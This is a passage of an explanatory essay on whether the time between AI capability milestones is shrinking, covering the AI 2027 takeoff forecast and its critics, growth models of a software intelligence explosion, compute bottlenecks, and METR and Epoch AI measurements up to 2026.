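The lower two rows fit interpolation by share of work. In the top row, the published 0.3 is below 0.40 because of the 15% chance that the gap is zero. Including those zero outcomes lowers the median from 4 human-only years to just under 3.4, which makes the interval about 0.33 years, or 0.3 after rounding. The same calculation puts the 90th percentile at about 0.95 years, the figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland give.

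The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives an upper figure of 56 years for the step to superintelligent researcher, which looks like a slip for 5.6. At these multipliers, 380 human-only years would take about 6 calendar years, and the forecast's date range for that milestone ends in 2034.

The gaps between the published median dates do not shrink. The three milestones after the coder are dated July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028, so the gaps, counting from the coder, are 4, 4 and 5 months. This is because each date is the median for the whole path up to that point. Every step has a small chance of taking extremely long, and as these chances accumulate they push the later medians back. The medians of the separate steps add up to only about nine months, while the median for the whole path is about a year. In the AI 2027 story, whose timing was set earlier, the gaps are 5, 3 and 1 months.

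### A thin margin

Human-only time grows by a factor of 4.75 from the first step to the second, and by 5 from the second to the third. The average multiplier is about 10 over the first step, 64 over the second and 594 over the third, so it grows by factors of 6.4 and 9.3. The intervals shrink because the multiplier grows more than human-only time does in both cases, though by a narrow margin in the first.

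The margin nearly disappears if every step runs at its starting multiplier. The intervals are then 4/5 = 0.8 years, 19/25 = 0.76 years and 95/250 = 0.38 years. If the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier were 15 instead of 25, the second interval would be 19/15 = 1.27 years, longer than the first. A multiplier of 15 is well within the range of both survey-based estimates.

Letting the multiplier rise during each step weakens this result. But the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are multiples of the 25, so changing the 25 should change them too. The table makes these changes for several values, including the ends of the 90% range from the method that gave 26. It leaves out the 15% chance of a zero gap.

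| Superhuman AI researcher's multiplier | Coder to researcher | To superintelligent researcher | To ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 years | 0.93 years | 0.50 years | 2.1 years |
| 15 | 0.49 years | 0.50 years | 0.27 years | 1.2 years |
| 25 | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.9 years |
| 139 | 0.23 years | 0.05 years | 0.03 years | 0.3 years |

With a multiplier of 15, the first two intervals are about equal, and with 8, the second is clearly longer. The final interval is the shortest in every row, and even the top row reaches ASI in about two years. A much lower multiplier therefore weakens the prediction of a fast takeoff less than it weakens the prediction that each interval is shorter than the one before it.

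The published ranges include none of this variation. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation varies the human-only times but fixes the multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, and they list this among the forecast's limitations.

Changing the human-only times can also remove the margin. Suppose humans needed 10 years instead of 5 to get from the automated median researcher to the superhuman one, which would lengthen the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher from 4 years to 9. With the original multipliers, the first two intervals would then be 0.89 and 0.94 years.

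The spacing of the milestones also affects how thin the margin looks. The step from coder to researcher covers 2.3 doublings of the multiplier, and the next step covers 3.3. The average doubling takes about 2.1 months in the first step, 1.1 in the second and 0.6 in the third. By this measure, progress clearly accelerates from the start, even though the first two published intervals are the same length.

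### Forecasters who expected a longer second interval

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them gave an aggregate of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, with an 80% range of 0 to 2.1 years. Three of them gave 1 year for the next step, to superintelligent AI researcher, with a range of 0.1 to 2.1 years, if the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Their estimate for the second step is nearly twice as long as for the first.

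They thought humans would need 11.5 years for the second step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. If that work takes 1 calendar year, the average multiplier is about 11.5, whereas the original forecast implies 64. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide.) So the disagreement seems to be about how much AI speeds up research.

FutureSearch's account supports this reading. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) argue that real-world experiments take weeks, months or years, and that *AI 2027* may underestimate how much this slows research. They expect the developments it describes to come much later, if they happen that way at all. Forecasts from three or four people, with wide ranges, are weak evidence that the interval will lengthen. But these were professional forecasters working with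 the same milestones, and they put the first two intervals in the opposite order.

### Guesswork in series

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, published a detailed critique, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, in April 2025. He calls the forecast "extremely forthright and thorough" but does not think it is strong evidence for any particular date. He objects that most of its guesses are in series, each feeding into the next, so our confidence in the final result should be lower than our confidence in any one step. An error in one estimate might not matter much if several methods were estimating the same quantity.

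The 95 years, for example, depend on the number of jumps to ASI and the size of a jump, and that size depends on the guesses of 10 and 5 research-years. Only the multiplier of 25 is based on two usable estimates, and those share a factor.

Kokotajlo and Lifland do not really dispute this. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. That month they also replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has a slower median takeoff.

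Newman also suggested correcting for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo accepted that their estimates of when milestones arrive might share project planners' bias. Another commenter pointed out that for takeoff the bias would affect the human-only times, which are already long. Newman later put less weight on the argument because AI had progressed much faster than most people predicted.

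### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. For a multiplier of 2,000, the work that AI does not speed up can be at most 1/2,000 of the original total. Newman thought this unlikely. AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and some of these will be harder to automate than others.

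Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this objection in the forecast itself. They imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to a factor of 2. But if the AI chooses experiments that are each ten times as valuable, research can go far more than twice as fast, because researchers no longer have to do the same tasks as before.

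The reply shows that a task's share of working time does not by itself limit the speed of research, but it depends on better choices making up for slow work elsewhere. Newman objected that AI research consists of many different activities, and that progress is not simply the product of how well each one goes. For example, if AI could not yet judge the quality of creative writing, choosing better experiments might do little to improve a model's writing.

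In the comments, Newman supposed that AI research has 200 activities and that AI is no help with 10 of them, which make up 1% of the work. Research could then go at most 100 times faster. A commenter replied that speed is part of the milestone definitions, so a system that was only as good as humans at those 10 activities would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000 times.

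The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the more basic point that each milestone depends on a system's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at any skill that would otherwise slow the work down, so a system with a serious gap in its skills has not reached the milestone. Kokotajlo agreed and wrote that "our analysis stands firm".

In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and that under the broader definition he should withdraw his objection. But a broader milestone is also harder to reach, so he thought he might need to increase his estimates of the human-only times.

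In the formula, this moves the objection from m to D. If some activity is hard to automate, the milestone either arrives on time with a lower multiplier or arrives late with the full one. Greenblatt's definition rules out the lower multiplier, so the activity delays the milestone instead. The range of 1.5 to 10 years for getting from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher then has to cover every activity that might be hard to automate, and Newman thought it was too short.

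The exchange also distinguished automating research from having enough computing power for experiments. Even a system that beats humans at everything has a limited number of chips, so a multiplier in the hundreds or thousands requires it to learn far more from each experiment. One commenter guessed that the best employees use computing power 10 times better than the median ones, and that a superintelligent researcher, two such gaps further ahead, could use it 100 times better than the best employees. The eight friends in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey put the gap in research taste at only 3.25 times, or about 10 times over two gaps.

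In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman later sketched how a multiplier as high as the story's 2,500 might arise. The AI could choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and use 1/25 as much computing power. These factors multiply to 2,500, but he considers any one of them a remarkable achievement.

He also doubts the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder. Automating 80% of the work would make research five times faster only if the automated part took no time and nothing else, such as computing power or data, limited the research. Engineers also spend much of their time on work other than coding. If the multiplier were 3, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take 0.55 years instead of 0.40, and the next step would still take 0.30 years. ASI would come later, but the intervals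 would shrink more steeply.

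## Whether speed-ups outgrow rising difficulty

For every step, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to judge how long humans would need and how much AI would help. Other forecasters instead treat AI software as a quantity that grows continuously, and compare two effects of that growth. Improvements get harder to find, because researchers usually make the easy ones first, but better AI also supplies more or higher-quality research labour. Past data provide some evidence about both effects, so the comparison depends a little less on guesses about work that nobody has done yet.

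### The growth equation

Economists call the standard model of this kind semi-endogenous growth. Technology improves because people do research, but research effort has to keep rising to sustain a steady rate of improvement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, applies the model to AI software:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

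S is the level of software, R is research input and a is a constant. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when a gain in capability helps research as much as doubling the copies would. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

Research input combines labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C:

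R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to S. Davidson and Houlden hold C constant. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β), and each doubling of software changes the time to the next doubling by a factor of

2^(β − λα)

The doublings get shorter if λα, which measures the boost from extra labour, is larger than β. The ratio λα/β is r, so the threshold is r = 1. This r is measured against research labour, so it already includes the losses from duplicated work and scarce computing power that moved the threshold in the simpler formula above.

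Ord's r is 1 + λα − β in this equation. Davidson and Houlden's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. These give an r of 1.2 by their definition and 1.05 by Ord's, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. At these values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before research is automated, because human researchers face the same rising difficulty. To do this, we divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI, in Forethought's March 2025 paper.

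| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields. Its efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and the 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

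These figures mostly leave out new capabilities and gains from work done after a system's main training, such as fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson think each omission could make the figures too low by up to a factor of two, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast. For a scenario where hardware stays constant, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, which makes it unclear whether progress would accelerate.

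Davidson and Houlden start from the same image-recognition figure and make the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems (×2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other gains after the main training (×1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
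| No new, larger hardware on which to find easy improvements (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the distance between the final figure and the threshold. For example, the doubling for capability is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If we leave the other adjustments alone, r is about 1.02 using 1.7 and about 1.5 using 2.5. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two published doubling times for image-recognition efficiency, 9 and 16 months, so it also depends heavily on how people measured the same field.

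Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. They spread probability evenly across the range on a log scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which they report as a "~60%" chance that progress keeps accelerating after automation. That figure follows directly from their judgement about the range, and a modest shift of the range would move it below half.

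The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is even closer to the threshold. It is based mainly on the computing power needed to run a system at a fixed level of performance, rather than to train it. This is closer to what the feedback loop requires, because the computing power needed to run each system determines how many AI researchers a company can have. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by that of the second gives r = 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.89 for language models, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

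Tadepalli argues that r alone isn't enough, because many weak researchers may be unable to do what one strong researcher can. The model therefore divides research into tasks and separates efficiency from capability, the share of tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. When capability improves without efficiency, the same computing power is spread across more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

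Tadepalli estimates capability growth from the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Capability then has a return of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

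Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because the data cover past rather than current AI development. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

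### Three years of progress in one

If r is slightly above 1, each doubling is slightly shorter than the last, but how long the doublings take also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company fully automates its AI research. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

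With the median values in the growth equation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up research 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5 times. Extra speed helps more than extra researchers because it does not cause duplication. Together these make research about 15 times faster, not 900 (30 × 30). Davidson and Houlden also consider surveys, including those behind the AI 2027 forecast, and settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They go lower than most of the estimates because weaker systems may already have found some of the easier improvements before full automation.

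Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has a ceiling. They suppose that training the first fully automated system takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Software could also become more efficient than human learning, since people live too briefly to see much data and spend only part of their time on relevant material. Allowing for wide uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above that first system. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

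If every input takes its median value, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. By a rough calculation, software progress at that point is only about 30% faster than it was just after automation, and it slows down from then on. Most of the speed in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down too soon.

| Overall AI progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
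|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means the amount that all sources together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from growing computing power. The simulation holds computing power fixed, so all progress has to come from software, and 3 years of overall progress requires 6 years' worth of software progress. A company whose software research goes 8 times faster for a year therefore makes 4 years of overall progress. Making 10 years of overall progress in one year would require an average speed-up of 20.

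Davidson and Houlden say that at most one significant figure of their results should be taken seriously. They give about a 20% chance that events would move faster than in the median AI 2027 forecast. Their results don't change much when they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation.

### Getting more from each experiment

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 takeoff forecast in December 2025, also simulates continuous growth but keeps milestones as markers. Its three stages use the same underlying formulas. The first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. For this stage, the model starts from the trend in METR's time horizon and adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with research.

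The middle stage runs from automated coding to an AI that can do all of AI research. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research and how good AI already is at choosing and interpreting experiments (its research taste). In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, becoming first a superintelligent researcher and then ASI.

Taste matters so much in this model because it can speed up research without more chips. As coding takes less effort, a company runs short of computing power for experiments, and further improvements in coding help less. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment. Suppose the next doubling of capability needs 1.5 times as much research progress as the last one, and the number of experiments per month stays the same. If better taste makes each experiment twice as valuable, the next doubling takes three quarters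 as long as the last. If it makes each experiment only 1.2 times as valuable, the next doubling takes 25% longer.

The developers call it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone is enough to make each doubling shorter than the last. Their fastest simulated takeoffs usually meet this condition. In other runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and the company needs more computing power to reach ASI.

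This seems closer to how AI might improve AI research than a general efficiency trend does, but taste is much harder to measure than efficiency. The developers say only some of their inputs are based on data. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when coding will be automated. The model also predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumes AI speeds up research less before then.

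### Can labour replace computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has a million AI researchers but enough chips for only a thousand useful experiments, another million researchers may add very little. The speed-up multiplier then stops growing while the work keeps getting harder, so each milestone takes longer to reach than the one before.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research output, however much labour there is. The table illustrates this for two inputs that start out equally important, when only labour grows, and ignores duplicated work.

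| σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 17× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden's equation assumes that σ is exactly 1. In a model like theirs, any value below 1 eventually stops the acceleration, though possibly not for a long time. At 0.9, the limit on the pace of research is so high that AI might reach superintelligence before the limit mattered, while at 0.5 even unlimited AI labour could only double the pace.

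Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that acceleration is possible with σ above 1 if the returns to research are high enough. With σ below 1, acceleration continues indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think that condition is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

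They estimate σ from what companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 firm-years, give σ = 2.58 by this method.

The result reverses if research depends on experiments about as large as the leading models. These models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

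Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing power at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is one of the two inputs to the −0.10 estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The 2.58 estimate is also doubtful because companies were buying computing power to train larger models anyway, not only because it had become cheap relative to staff.

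The main question is therefore how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if researchers always need to test ideas on models near the current frontier, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments, because companies use the same efficiency gains to make the frontier models more capable.

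If researchers could learn as much by extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. This gain is large, but it comes only once, and in Whitfill and Wu's model a constant gain does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, which is one way for research taste to improve.

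Work from 2026 has not resolved the dispute. GovAI concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the pair's own findings inconclusive. The paper suggests that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much doubling their staff or computing power would help.

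Training may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for frontier training runs, compared with 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a company had enough computing power to use them, so capability would stagnate on fixed hardware. But companies may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

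### The slow-corporation argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend large speed-ups by asking what would happen if researchers became slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
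| Quality of staff | None above today's median | Like a leading AI company | All world-class |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in the same direction, so he expects it to make progress at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slower staff would be a disaster but faster staff would hardly help has to explain why extra labour would stop being useful at just the level today's companies have.

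Complementary inputs would explain it. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of growing wheat, where losing 99% of the water ruins the harvest but having 100 times more barely helps. The formula behind the table above gives the same pattern. With σ = 0.5, cutting labour 50-fold makes research about 25 times slower, while raising it 50-fold makes research less than twice as fast. With σ = 1, the same changes in labour slow research or speed it up sevenfold. The argument therefore works only if σ is close to 1 or higher, at least over the range in question, and the data do not establish that.

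Greenblatt doubts that research only works well within a narrow balance of labour and chips, because the field's computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. But the number of researchers and the size of useful experiments also grew over that period, so this history doesn't show what happens when only labour grows.

His other reply imagines aliens with as much computing power as we have but who think 50 times more slowly. They could use the same argument to conclude that speeding up to our level would help them little, and they would be wrong. This is a fair reason not to assume that labour stops mattering exactly at the human level. The argument is weaker if companies hire staff and buy chips until an extra dollar on either is worth about the same, because they are then close to the right balance for their own researchers. Greenblatt answers that companies can't hire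 much faster or better people at any price, so they may well be short of what AI would supply.

The comparison seems to be a good reason to take a tenfold speed-up seriously, but it only weakly supports any particular number. It also concerns only the size of the initial jump. Greenblatt accepts that progress could slow soon afterwards if the returns to research were low enough, though he finds it hard to see how a company with a speed-up of more than 20 times would fail to make three years of overall progress in one year.

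### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three responses, one for each link in the loop:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

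The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research inputs, including computing power. They take both efficiency and inputs to be tripling every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7 raises the score by roughly 6.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

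Nobody has directly measured how much engineers' productivity rises with each point, so the estimate relies on a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

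The true figure could be lower than 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. The 15% requirement is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year. If we use that figure instead of threefold, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% a point, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the requirement is higher.

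Their conclusion that the feedback is too weak is therefore tentative. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response is increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GovAI likewise judges that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

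Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI may be good at improving only some parts of AI development, such as making code run faster on chips. If that code already gets half the performance the chips allow, it can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then speed up briefly, then slow down once the parts that AI couldn't improve became the bottleneck.

The speed of progress may also be a poor guide to when the threshold is passed. Burtsev expresses a similar condition as a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size in the next development cycle. In his model, other inputs can drive fast progress while this number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

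## What measurements up to 2026 show

On most of the measures that researchers track, AI progressed faster in 2026 than in 2023. That alone doesn't show that one AI milestone brought the next one sooner, because companies were also buying far more computing power and changing how they trained their systems. Either change could have shortened the time between milestones without help from AI. We need to know whether comparable milestones have come closer together and, if so, how much AI contributed.

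### Doublings of the time horizon

The best-known series of comparable milestones comes from METR's time horizon, the measure that Tadepalli used. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each AI system attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR explains on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the system can do, not how long it can work alone. Systems are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete.

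Each doubling of the horizon can count as a milestone, so the doubling time is the interval between milestones. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimate with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
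|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses the old estimates for them.)

The doublings come faster in later years with either set of tasks. But changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time for the period since 2024 by nearly a fifth. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months. On this measure, the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to three or four.

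The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals five or six weeks of progress. The choice of tasks can matter more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole set but only about 7 on the tasks that METR had kept private, a difference of about three months of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap just reflects how few long tasks there are. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

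METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that limit, and METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. By then, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing most of the company's new code. The measurements therefore became unreliable just when they might have begun to reflect AI's help with research.

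Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, adding tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this does not by itself suggest that the intervals are still shrinking.

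Doublings of the horizon may also get easier even if research does not speed up. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a system that could always notice and repair its own mistakes could finish a task of any length. As AI approaches that point, each doubling requires a smaller improvement than the last. Redwood Research thinks this is already happening on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, where the horizon seems to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. In the earlier formula, the human-only time D would fall with each doubling, so the intervals would shrink even if the multiplier stayed constant.

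AI's time horizon may be growing more slowly on companies' everyday work than METR's trend indicates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research had estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen company tasks was a half or a third of METR's, and did not think the gap was growing quickly. The more recent OpenAI data suggest that the gap is growing quickly.

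### One break in 2024, and perhaps another

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any single set of tasks than METR's horizon does. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. At those rates, a ten-point gain took about 15 months before April 2024 and about 8 months after. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the intervals shortened once and then stayed about the same.

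Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including the index and METR's horizon, and checking how well each curve predicts later results. The curves range from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in finite time. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

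Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps steepening. Epoch AI can't rule out such a curve, because several fit the data nearly as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

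AI help can hardly explain the change of pace in 2024. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase was still in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025, almost a year after the pace changed. Epoch AI instead points to several changes that came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers spent more computing power on each answer. Human researchers could have made all of these changes without much help from AI.

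A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025, though the evidence comes mostly from one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

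That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later gains look larger, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

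The unreleased models also make a difference. An earlier estimate, from one of the system cards (technical reports) that Anthropic publishes with its models, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he rejects that reading because of the newer internal models. A year of data from one company is enough to take a second shortening seriously, but it's much weaker evidence than several years of public results from many developers.

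### How much of the work AI does

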